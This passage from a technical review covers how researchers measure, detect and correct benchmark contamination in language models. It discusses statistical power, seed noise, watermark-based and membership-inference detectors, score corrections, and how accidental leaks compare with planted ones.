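The design is large enough to detect effects like the roughly 15 points that Bordt and colleagues found from four copies in a 774M model, but it has too few questions to detect the one or two points that a single copy may add. Even with pairing, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 2,900 questions, and detecting a 1-point effect takes about 11,800. So a non-significant result in the one-copy group wouldn't show that one copy is harmless. The confidence interval would show which effect sizes are consistent with the data.

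Free-form answers add another source of noise if the model samples them, because the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. With K answers per question from each model, Miller's formula for the smallest detectable effect is

δ = 2.8 · √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n)

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' true success rates, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' average sampling variances. In his example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More answers can't reduce ω², so they can lower the detectable effect only so far. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that sampling noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging out sampling noise in controlled experiments can reveal differences several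 times smaller.

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. In a leakage experiment, a lower temperature would also make memorised solutions easier to reproduce.

### Errors that the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the choice of questions as the main source of random variation. It does not account for variation between training runs or checkpoints, or for the number of results examined.

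| Source of error | How it would show in the results | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | A repeat gives a different gap, or leaked and unleaked scores shift together | Several pairs of runs |
| Data order | The gap changes when the same text comes in a different order | A new order for each pair, shared by both runs |
| Choice of checkpoint | The gap is large at one checkpoint and small at its neighbours | Choosing the checkpoint in advance; averaging several |
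| Several comparisons | One dose or benchmark stands out without any trend around it | A stricter threshold, or one test for a trend |

**Training seeds.** Madaan and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random initialisation. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points on HellaSwag, 0.80 on ARC-Challenge and 1.11 on HumanEval. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 1.1 points on ARC-Challenge. It would have the same standard deviation if the two runs disagreed on 15% of the benchmark's 1,165 questions, independently from question to question, so the paired standard error may already cover much of this noise.

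A standard error that treats answers as independent doesn't account for many answers changing together. On MMLU with lettered options, differences between seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, whereas two models guessing independently on 14,042 questions would typically differ by about 0.5. This is probably because guessing models tend to favour one letter, and a different seed can change which one. Continuations of one checkpoint probably vary less than these models did, because the remaining random choices are mainly the order of the text and the positions of the copies.

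Opoku and Banahene's experiment with arithmetic practice shows how seed noise can change a conclusion. They used ten seeds per condition and measured how much better each model did on the original wording than on rewrites. Leaking the test questions raised this advantage by 4.3 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 2.0 points in SmolLM2-360M. Only the smaller effect was statistically significant, because the standard deviation between clean runs was 6.1 points for Qwen and 1.6 for SmolLM2. With one seed, the Qwen result could easily have shown a large effect or none.

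They therefore treat the training run as the unit of analysis, averaging over the questions within each run and then testing whether the averages differ between conditions. Pooling all the questions from ten runs as if they were independent would make the result look far more certain than it is. In the worked design, suppose an extra shift between runs has a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest effect the paired comparison could detect would then be 4.4 points instead of 3.4 with one pair of runs, but about 2.7 with five pairs.

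Using the same data order in the clean and contaminated runs removes most of the order's effect on the difference between their scores. It doesn't show whether the result would hold for another order, a limitation shared by Kocyigit and colleagues' translation experiments. If the two runs accidentally used different orders, their scores would differ on the zero-copy questions too.

In one run that Heineman and colleagues examined, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. An experimenter who reports the largest gap at any checkpoint will therefore overstate the inflation. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints in each run reduces the noise, and in their tests it made small models somewhat better at predicting which training corpus would perform better at a larger scale. In a leakage experiment, this works only once the gap has stopped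 falling quickly, because averaging over the steep part of the decline would mix the peak inflation with what remains.

Heineman and colleagues also trained twenty models with different initialisations or data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run. Researchers can therefore use checkpoint noise to identify unreliable benchmarks with little extra compute, though this correlation doesn't make it a substitute for repeated runs.

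If four doses are each tested against the zero-copy group at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to about 19%. With eight checkpoints and two measures, there would be 64 tests, and about three would give false alarms if the leak did nothing. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For the four doses, this raises the smallest effect the paired comparison can detect from 3.4 to 4.1 points. The correction can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

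A single test for whether inflation rises with the number of copies avoids most of this problem and uses all 5,000 questions. It can't show whether one copy is enough to inflate scores, because the 64-copy group alone could produce the trend.

The figures are also too optimistic if the experimenter keeps related questions together when assigning them to groups. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. With the same increase in the worked example, the 6.3-point threshold for comparing two groups would rise to about 19 points.

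## Using deliberately contaminated models to test detectors and correct scores

Contaminated models are also useful for testing detectors, which are methods of judging from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. When a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders can't check whether a detector is right. In a controlled experiment, researchers know which items leaked and how often, so they can count correct detections and false alarms. They can also test methods of correcting a contaminated score, because the corrected score should match the score from the clean run.

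### What a fair test requires

Most detectors are membership inference attacks. They compute a number from the probabilities the model gives to a text and use it to classify the text as seen or unseen in training. For example, a detector may classify a text as seen if its average loss is unusually low. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen seen item above a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

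The seen and unseen items have to come from the same distribution. Otherwise a detector can score well by using differences between the texts that are unrelated to the model. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as seen and those from 2023 onwards as unseen. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Das, Zhang and Tramèr in which a simple classifier used only the words in each article, without a language model. It correctly identified 94.7% of the seen articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones, far better than the best detector proposed for that test set. *SoK* (2024), a review of these evaluations, found strong differences of this kind in every test set assembled after a model's release.

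Cleaning the data can create such a difference too. If the experimenter removes duplicates from the training text and removes unseen documents that match it, but never compares the unseen documents with one another, duplicate pairs survive only among the unseen documents. On some test sets built in a similar way, a word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.86. This is another reason to remove near-duplicates before randomly assigning items to groups.

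Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order of the training data. Developers shuffle their data, so the text just before a checkpoint comes from the same distribution as the text just after it. Wang and colleagues took Pythia models from near the end of their first pass over the data and sampled text from both sides of that point. Classifiers without access to the model had AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.505, which is close to chance, as expected when both samples come from the same distribution. Six published attacks did hardly better, with AUROCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

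With n seen and n unseen items, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about

SE = √(1 / (6n))

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 items of each kind, which gives a standard error of 0.013, so the test could reliably detect only an AUROC of about 0.54 or more. Their result therefore rules out a good detector among the six but not a very weak one. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such results. A single pass over a huge dataset may leave little trace of any one text, and seen and unseen texts may overlap so much that the distinction blurs. Randomly assigning benchmark items and removing near-duplicates largely avoids the overlap.

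A fair test also needs realistic doses and a check for false alarms, both on a clean model and on items held out from the contaminated one. A few clean tests are not enough for this check, because a detector with a 15% false alarm rate has about a one in five chance of raising no alarms in ten independent clean tests.

### STAMP

STAMP, the method of Rastogi and colleagues, creates the unseen comparison texts before a benchmark is published. It works as follows:

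1. A language model rewrites every question several times, adding a different watermark to each version. At each token, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random "green" part of the vocabulary, and the program makes green tokens slightly more likely.
2. The benchmark's owner publishes one version and keeps the others private.
3. To test a model, the owner measures its perplexity on every version. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a lower value means that the model predicts the text better.
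4. For each question i, the owner computes the difference d_i between the perplexity of the public version and the average perplexity of the private ones, then limits the most extreme differences ("clipping").
5. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average difference is below zero:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average difference across the n questions, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. A model that never trained on the public version should not favor it.

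Rastogi and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and rewrote them with Llama 3 70B. They scattered one copy of the public version through web text and continued Pythia 1B's pre-training on the resulting 6.7 billion tokens. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data.

| Benchmark | STAMP | Without watermarks | Without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.00012 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
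| ARC-Challenge | 0.00028 | 0.0051 | 0.07 |
| MMLU | 0.00070 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| GSM8K | 0.0000066 | 0.0014 | 0.02 |

Each figure is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had not trained on the benchmark. Five membership inference attacks had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.52 when used to distinguish the public versions from the private ones.

Both results can be true because STAMP combines weak evidence from many questions. A p-value of 0.00012 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.7. Dividing this by √1,000 gives an average shift of only 0.12 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the model assigns a higher probability to the public version for about 55% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. This shift is far too small to identify individual leaked questions, but over a thousand questions it is clear evidence of a leak. STAMP also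 detected contamination when only 40% of a benchmark's questions had leaked.

The private versions are a better comparison than the original questions would be. A word-counting classifier distinguished original questions from rewritten ones with an AUROC of 0.83 or 0.84 on three of the four benchmarks, but its AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.57 when distinguishing public from private versions.

Rastogi and colleagues also checked for false alarms. Before the continued pre-training, the test gave p-values between 0.31 and 0.54 for Pythia 1B on the same public and private versions. For the contaminated model, it gave p-values between 0.15 and 0.56 on held-out questions with the same watermark. These checks make it very likely that the leak caused the small p-values, but they cover only one choice of keys per benchmark.

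Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, tested STAMP on clean models with 1,000 random choices of keys. At a threshold that should give a 5% false alarm rate, the rate on MMLU reached 15.8% even without clipping. Some keys happen to produce text that is easier for a model, which shifts the differences for many questions in the same direction. The t-test doesn't account for this shift because it assumes the questions are independent.

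With clipping, the false-alarm rate was too high for every model and dataset tested. This is probably because a single rewritten question can have an extremely high perplexity, while averaging over several private versions dampens such extremes. The largest differences are then mostly positive, so clipping them pulls the average below zero. The bias was larger with eight private versions than with four, which fits this explanation.

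A p-value of 0.0001 from STAMP therefore doesn't necessarily mean that only one in 10,000 clean models would be falsely flagged. One remedy would be for the benchmark's owner to choose the public version of each question independently at random. The owner could then simulate those choices thousands of times and count how often a t-statistic as extreme as the real one arises by chance.

STAMP doesn't work for benchmarks that are already public, and it needs the model's token probabilities. Huang and colleagues propose a watermark made of unusual word pairings, which an outsider can detect from generated text alone. However, they have tested it only in fine-tuning.

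### Detection compared with score gains

A p-value doesn't show how much a leak raised the score. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) measured both the p-value and the score increase in one-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens. They also rewrote the questions with a watermark, but their test doesn't need private versions. It runs the model over each watermarked question and counts how often the model's most probable next token is "green", meaning one the watermark favors. About half of these tokens should be green in a clean model, and more than half in a model that has picked up the watermark.

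During the middle half of training, they replaced 0, 4, 8 or 16 ordinary batches with batches of watermarked questions and answers from three benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy gain in percentage points, with the p-value in brackets.

| Contaminated batches | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0.5) | 0 (0.5) | 0 (0.13) |
| 4 | 4.3 (0.001) | 3.1 (0.06) | 5.1 (0.000002) |
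| 8 | 9.5 (0.000003) | 9.9 (0.00003) | 10.2 (below 10⁻¹²) |
| 16 | 18.2 (below 10⁻¹²) | 24.9 (below 10⁻¹²) | 23.5 (below 10⁻¹²) |

Gains of about ten points were easy to detect, but a three-point gain on ARC-Challenge, the shortest of the three benchmarks, was not. For a similar gain, a longer benchmark gives a smaller p-value because it has more tokens to count. On the MMLU questions, models of three sizes had p-values near 0.00001 when they had gained about six points, although the smallest needed four times as many contaminated batches as the largest to gain that much. This suggests that the test responds to how much a model has memorised, not only to the number of exposures.

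These gains are for a test prompt worded differently from the leaked text. When the prompt used the leaked wording, 16 contaminated batches raised accuracy by 32 to 37 points.

Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean, but that probability also depends on how common leaks are. Their experiment's design also made contamination easier to detect. A batch holds about a million tokens, roughly twice the length of the three benchmarks combined, so each contaminated batch may have presented every question twice. Only about 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary text followed the last contaminated batch. The experiment had no condition with a single exposure.

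### CoDeC and familiarity with a dataset

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDeC, a detection method that works on existing datasets. It measures how well a model predicts each item alone, then with another item from the same dataset placed before it. The added item usually improves the prediction if the dataset is new to the model, but may not help, or may even interfere, if the model was trained on it. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items that the model predicts less well with the added item.

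These scores separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9%. But the seen datasets were mostly parts of large training corpora, such as Wikipedia and ArXiv, while the unseen ones were later benchmarks, news and other recent text. The comparison therefore doesn't meet the requirement that both groups come from the same distribution. OLMo 7B's checkpoints provide more convincing evidence. Nearly all datasets started with scores around 50%, and the seen and unseen ones separated within the first 10,000 training steps.

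Even so, CoDeC can't show that particular test items leaked. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. They acknowledge that the score reflects familiarity with a type of data and doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training corpus. In a leakage experiment, CoDeC would probably flag held-out items along with the leaked ones. It can also fail completely on a heavily tuned model such as GPT-OSS 20B, whose CoDeC score was above 99% on every dataset.

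### How detection depends on the dose

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test items into their own training data at known rates. Developers could calibrate a detector on these items, then use it to correct scores for accidental leaks. Wei, Li and colleagues tested the idea on the Hubble models that an overlapping team (Wei and colleagues) had trained with up to 256 copies of randomly chosen test items.

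The table shows the AUROC of one detector, Min-K%++, on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Min-K%++ takes the probability the model assigned to each token, adjusts it for how predictable that position was, and averages the lowest results.

| Benchmark | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.563 | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| PIQA | 0.566 | 0.757 | 0.997 |
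| PopQA | 0.551 | 0.724 | 0.995 |
| HellaSwag | 0.550 | 0.764 | 1.000 |

A detector that is perfect at 64 copies can thus be nearly useless at one copy. A better statistic may not help much, since even a comparison with the clean twin model, which outsiders wouldn't have, gave AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60 at one copy. Pooling the doses hides this problem. Min-K%++ had an overall AUROC of 0.731 on MMLU, which doesn't describe its performance at either one copy or 64.

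If the detector's scores for clean and leaked items follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.56 means that a threshold that flags 5% of clean items flags only about 8% of leaked ones. If 30% of a benchmark has leaked, about 60% of the flagged items are clean.

### Correcting a contaminated score

A correction needs two predictions for each test item i. Let m_i be the probability that the item leaked, and c_i the probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak. To obtain m_i, Wei and colleagues convert the detector's score s_i into a probability with a method called Platt scaling:

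m_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a · s_i + b)))

They fit the two numbers a and b on the deliberately inserted items and on known clean items. For c_i, they use another language model's confidence in the correct answer, calibrated on clean items, as a measure of difficulty.

Let y_i be 1 if the contaminated model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. The combined estimate of the clean score is

(1/n) · Σ [m_i · c_i + (1 − m_i) · y_i]

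It mostly keeps the real answer when the item is probably clean, and mostly uses the prediction when the item has probably leaked. Here is an example with four questions:

| Question | Answer y | Probability of a leak m | Predicted clean success c | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 + 0.90 = 0.98 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 + 0 = 0.06 |
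| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 |

The uncorrected score is 75%. The contributions add up to 2.01, so the combined estimate is about 50%.

A simpler method weights each answer by 1 − m_i, which in effect removes the items that probably leaked. In the example, this gives 1.2 / 2.1, or 57%. Imputation replaces every answer with its prediction c_i, which gives 55%.

Wei and colleagues compared these methods on simulated benchmarks of 500 items, 30% of them leaked. Each method estimated the clean twin's accuracy on the same items. The table gives the root-mean-square error on MMLU over 1,000 simulations, in percentage points. In the last two columns, only easy or only hard items leaked, with 64 or 256 copies each.

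| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy items leaked | Hard items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Removal by weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

When items leak at random, the combined method works very well at 16 copies or more. When the harder items leak, removing them overestimates the true score, even with a perfect detector. Suppose a clean model would solve 10% of the hard items, which make up 30% of the benchmark, and 50% of the rest. Its true score is 38%. If every hard item leaks and the model memorises all the answers, the score rises to 65%. Removing the leaked items leaves only the easier ones and gives 50%, which is 12 points too high.

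The combined method also had an error of 15.4 points in that case, so it is not a general solution. When easy items leaked, every correction made the score less accurate, because the model would have answered most of those items correctly anyway. A developer who doesn't know which items leaked can't tell which case applies. The difficulty predictions may also be unreliable, because the second language model, Qwen3 8B, has undisclosed training data and could have trained on the same benchmarks.

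Spiking a model with ten examples, spread across doses, was enough to calibrate removal by weighting, because Platt scaling fits only two parameters. Imputation needed several hundred clean examples to do as well. But the ten-example result comes from heavy leaks, which the detector identifies easily. When the signal is weak, just showing that an AUROC of 0.56 is better than chance takes about 360 seen and 360 unseen items.

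The number of copies matters as much when developers calibrate on other text. With 64 or 256 copies, calibrating a related detector on inserted Wikipedia passages reduced the error of the PopQA score from 24.0 to 5.8 points. With one copy, this calibration increased the error on all five benchmarks, for example from 0.9 to 5.7 points on HellaSwag.

Wei and colleagues also used Singh and colleagues' estimated performance gain to choose a detection threshold. This method needs no inserted items, but it did badly at low doses too. With one copy, it increased the error on PIQA and HellaSwag from 0.9 to about 10 points.

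The simulations probably make correction look easier than it would be in practice. They cover only exact copies, but some accidental leaks would be paraphrases. They also take the answers to clean items from the clean twin, which removes random differences between the two training runs. A developer would have only the contaminated model.

When contamination is light, reporting the uncorrected score with its uncertainty is usually safer than correcting it. In these simulations, the uncorrected error with one leaked copy was at most 2.4 points. This applies only to the model as tested, since later post-training may bring back hidden inflation.

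## Whether simulated leakage resembles accidental leakage

The correction methods that worked on Hubble, and any estimates of score inflation from controlled experiments, will apply to other models only if accidental leaks behave like planted ones. To check this, researchers need to measure accidental leaks, which they can usually do only when developers publish the training data.

### Near-exact copies in training data

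Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of the web corpus FineWeb-Edu for each of their 44,000 benchmark questions. They found the longest run of text that a question shared with the corpus and divided its length by the length of the question. A value of 1 means the corpus contains the whole question word for word. Most questions had no significant overlap. The questions with high values came mostly from BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Easy, and usually had fewer than ten such matches.

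High overlap with the corpus doesn't always reveal the answer. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about passages, and many of its matches contained only the passage. An ARC-Easy question about the best insulation for an icehouse appeared in the corpus with all four options, but the correct one, "foam blocks", wasn't marked.

Other searches also found few near-exact copies. *FLUX* (2026), which presents a pre-training corpus, checked about 62 million documents (60 billion tokens) against nine benchmarks. Its filter flagged 243 documents, which matched 517 benchmark items. Of these, 322 were from MMLU. Even if they were all different test questions, they would make up only about 2.3% of MMLU. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora. For nine of twelve benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items had a match in any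 sample. The complete corpora are far larger, so they probably contain a larger share of each benchmark.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search engine for exact text in very large corpora, traces leaked items to several sources. Some benchmarks take their questions from the web. Online quizzes and newer benchmarks reuse items from older ones, papers and blogs quote items as examples, and some questions just happen to match text already online. For a large majority of the flagged items, the corpus contained both the question and the correct answer. Many accidental leaks may therefore look much like the question-and-answer pairs that experimenters insert, although a search for exact text finds this kind most easily.

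### Duplicates in different words

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, which are training texts that teach a model to solve a test item without sharing its wording. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data of Olmo 3 contains a different function that does the same thing. The researchers searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, in two steps:

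1. An embedding model turned every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. For two lists u and v, the cosine similarity is (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖). The researchers kept the 0.1% of training texts most similar to each test item.
2. A language model judged 100 of these candidates per item from each dataset, and a stronger model checked the ones it accepted.

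The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, but none for the MuSR puzzles. Even in combination, standard filters removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

The MBPP result is fairly secure, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs when checked against the researchers' own labels. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would yield at least one false duplicate more than 99% of the time, so the figure depends heavily on how many of these mistakes the second model caught. The figure could also be too low, because the first judge missed 30% of one type of CodeForces duplicate and the search covered very little of the pre-training data.

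Semantic duplicates may be far more common than near-exact copies. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts are duplicates, their share of all training examples is

0.40 · 0.001 = 0.0004

or 4 in 10,000 for a typical MBPP problem. The 243 documents flagged in FLUX are about 4 in a million, for nine benchmarks together. The corpora and the units differ, but a hundredfold gap is hard to dismiss.

It is debatable whether all of these duplicates count as contamination. MBPP consists of basic exercises, and any large collection of Python code will include functions that flatten lists. A model that trains on such functions learns some Python, and its MBPP score is inflated only to the extent that it overstates how well the model programs in general. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems, its score on HumanEval also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so much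 of the benefit may have been a real improvement in programming.

### Estimates from released models

Developers' own estimates of the effect vary widely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives estimated gains of up to 8 percentage points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, according to Bordt and colleagues. Meta flagged 52% of the items in the Natural Questions benchmark but found virtually no effect. For each benchmark, Meta chose the detection threshold that gave the largest significant gain, which tends to bias the estimates upwards.

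Meta took this method from Singh and colleagues, who studied 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. They concluded in 2024 that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because their searches missed contaminated items. Searches that ignored matches occurring only once in the training data missed relevant contamination, so Singh and colleagues inferred that even one occurrence matters.

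This seems to conflict with *Train Once, Answer All*, in which four copies raised accuracy by only about one point. But a question with one exact match may also appear elsewhere in slightly different words, and may be easier than average, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of a single exposure.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a very different kind of leak. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a problem description and the code from before the fix, and the evaluation runs tests that the model can't see. The fixes and release notes are public, so a model can train on the solutions without training on the benchmark itself.

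OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) over 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Leaked knowledge also seems to have helped GPT-5.2 pass the tests for a Django task, which required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

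GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If leaks explained all 31, they would account for 6.2 points of the model's benchmark score. This figure is rough, since the model may have solved some of these tasks without a leak, and leaks may have helped with easier tasks. OpenAI does not estimate how much leaks inflated the score. Controlled experiments have mostly planted complete test items, so they provide little evidence about leaks through release notes and later versions of the code.

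### How the two kinds of leak differ

| Feature | Accidental leaks | Common simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Usually few near-exact copies, sometimes many reworded versions | One to several hundred exact copies |
| Spacing | Mostly scattered, because developers shuffle their data | Scattered, or all within a short period |
| Format | Web pages, quizzes, code repositories, sometimes the benchmark's own files | Often the exact test prompt |
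| Position | Any stage, including post-training | Often late in pre-training |
| What follows | Often a great deal of other text, then post-training | Often little text and no post-training |
| Which items | Those that people reuse or discuss, or that resemble common tasks | A random selection, or the whole benchmark |

Leaking randomly selected items gives the average effect over all items, whereas accidental leaks may favour items of a particular difficulty. In Spiesberger and colleagues' data, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. A leak of easy items raises the score less than a leak of randomly selected items.

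### Why a simulation might overstate the inflation

Kocyigit and colleagues warned that a model has little time to forget benchmark data leaked late in training. They consider copies spread throughout training more realistic, because developers commonly shuffle their data.

Some real leaks do happen late in training. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, which is used after pre-training. The Olmo team has since fixed this error. Spiesberger and colleagues also found reworded MBPP problems in all the post-training datasets. A late, concentrated leak is therefore a reasonable simulation of a mistake in post-training data, but a poor one of a web page that quotes a test question.

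Using the exact test prompt is harder to defend. The results in Infini-gram mini suggest that questions and answers often leak together, but a web page is unlikely to match the wording and layout of an evaluation prompt. A match can greatly increase score inflation, as it did in Sander and colleagues' watermarking experiments. Experimenters can reduce this problem by randomly assigning each leaked item to one of several layouts.

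### Why it might understate the inflation

Most simulations plant only exact copies, not reworded versions. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of reworded versions by fine-tuning three base models on 10,000 examples for ten epochs. In the contaminated runs, 500 of the examples were reworded MuSR puzzles, made by writing four versions each of 125 puzzles. Using four versions per puzzle matches their estimate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples for each test item. The table shows the contaminated models' lead over the clean ones after ten epochs, in percentage points.

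| Model | Puzzles with reworded versions in the training data | Other MuSR puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

This experiment is only partly realistic, although Spiesberger and colleagues call it ecologically valid. The rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises resemble ordinary code, while the searched data contained no duplicates of MuSR. Over ten epochs, the model was also trained on versions of each puzzle 40 times, right at the end of training. For Olmo 3, the two runs did equally well on the other puzzles after five epochs, and part of the later gap came from the clean model getting worse. The experiment shows that reworded items can inflate scores substantially, but not that they do so at this rate in pre-training.

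Exact copies may also have a narrower effect than reworded ones. In the latest version of the paper, fine-tuning on exact copies of half of MBPP raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 points on the other. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points, respectively. An experimenter who plants only exact copies could therefore underestimate how much a leak of some items raises scores on the rest.

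Inserting all the copies in one block can also understate the final score inflation, since copies spread through training tended to leave more inflation in the translation experiments. Experimenters can avoid this by starting from an early checkpoint and scattering the copies over a long run, but a short continuation leaves little room to spread them out.

Model size is another concern. Singh and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from contamination when they still have room to improve. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same tendency across more than 20 models tested on contaminated and clean items, but no consistent advantage on MMLU. A result from a small model may therefore understate the effect in a large one. But developers also train large models on more text, which dilutes the leak and gives the model longer to forget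 it. Few pre-training experiments go beyond 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows how these effects balance in the largest models.

An experiment that ends with pre-training misses any score inflation that returns during post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim's results suggest that this inflation is a few points, but the estimate is very uncertain.

Whether a simulation overstates or understates the effect of leakage thus depends on which accident the experimenter wants to simulate. If a test question was quoted a few times during a long pre-training run, simulating this with a late leak in the exact test prompt probably overstates the score inflation. Benchmarks like MBPP have many close equivalents in ordinary training data, so an experiment with a few exact copies probably understates the total effect, at least if the equivalents count as leaks.

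### Both kinds of leak in forecasting models

Yang and colleagues studied both accidental and planted leaks in time series foundation models. These models train on many series of measurements and then forecast series they have not trained on. One of them, Chronos, turns the measurements into tokens and predicts them much as a language model predicts text.

For the accidental leak, Yang and colleagues used records from rain gauges in the United States. They cut these into 576-day windows, with 512 days as context and 64 to forecast. After converting the units, they compared 300 windows day by day with Chronos's published training files, and 299 matched exactly. The comparison group was 300 windows from other gauges in the same network and the same years, which the training files don't list.

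They avoided the more obvious comparison with rainfall recorded after the model's release. Chronos had a lower loss on recent windows than on older ones from the same stations, by about twice the gap between the two main groups. Recent rainfall was easier to predict, and even simple statistics of the raw data could distinguish recent windows from older ones to some extent. Researchers who compare old benchmark questions with newly written ones similarly risk confusing differences in the data with effects of contamination.

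The usual accuracy measures were of little use. About 73% of the days were dry, so a model's middle forecast was zero on most days. One standard error measure was identical for the smallest Chronos model and each larger one on at least 97% of windows. Yang and colleagues therefore used the loss, summed over the forecast period, and calculated

Δ = (mean loss on gauges in the training files) − (mean loss on the other gauges)

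If training on a gauge had helped, Δ would be negative. For the 46-million-parameter model, Δ was +5.0, with a 95% interval from −5.65 to 16.05. The mean loss on the other gauges was 134.65, so the largest advantage consistent with the interval is 5.65 / 134.65, or 4.2% of that mean.

The gauges in the training files were harder to forecast for any model, which could have hidden an advantage. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each window as

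d = (average daily rain in the forecast period) / (average day-to-day change in the context)

and adjusted the comparison for it. The adjusted limit was between 4.8% and 5.2% for the four Chronos models, or 5.2% to 5.7% when the calculation allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. Yang and colleagues also tested five models from three other families, whose published training data don't list these gauges. These models found the same windows harder too, and comparing Chronos with them gave a limit of 5.8%.

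Any advantage from having the gauges in the training files is therefore probably below about 5% to 6% of the loss. An advantage of 4.8% would mean that the model gave the observed values about 10% more probability on average. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if it was at least 11.5%. The 5% to 6% limit is lower because the measured difference happened to be in the opposite direction, so it does not measure the study's sensitivity. The limit also depends on the difficulty adjustment, since the gauges were not assigned to the training files at random.

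### How many planted exposures leave a trace

Yang and colleagues then continued training six models on a corpus with rainfall windows planted 1 to 32 times. Ten epochs turned these into 10 to 320 exposures. For each window z they measured the improvement

δ(z) = loss before training − loss after training

Training on rainfall also improves forecasts for windows that are not in the corpus, so they compared the planted windows with 400 others that they had left out. They used two tests for each combination of dose and form:

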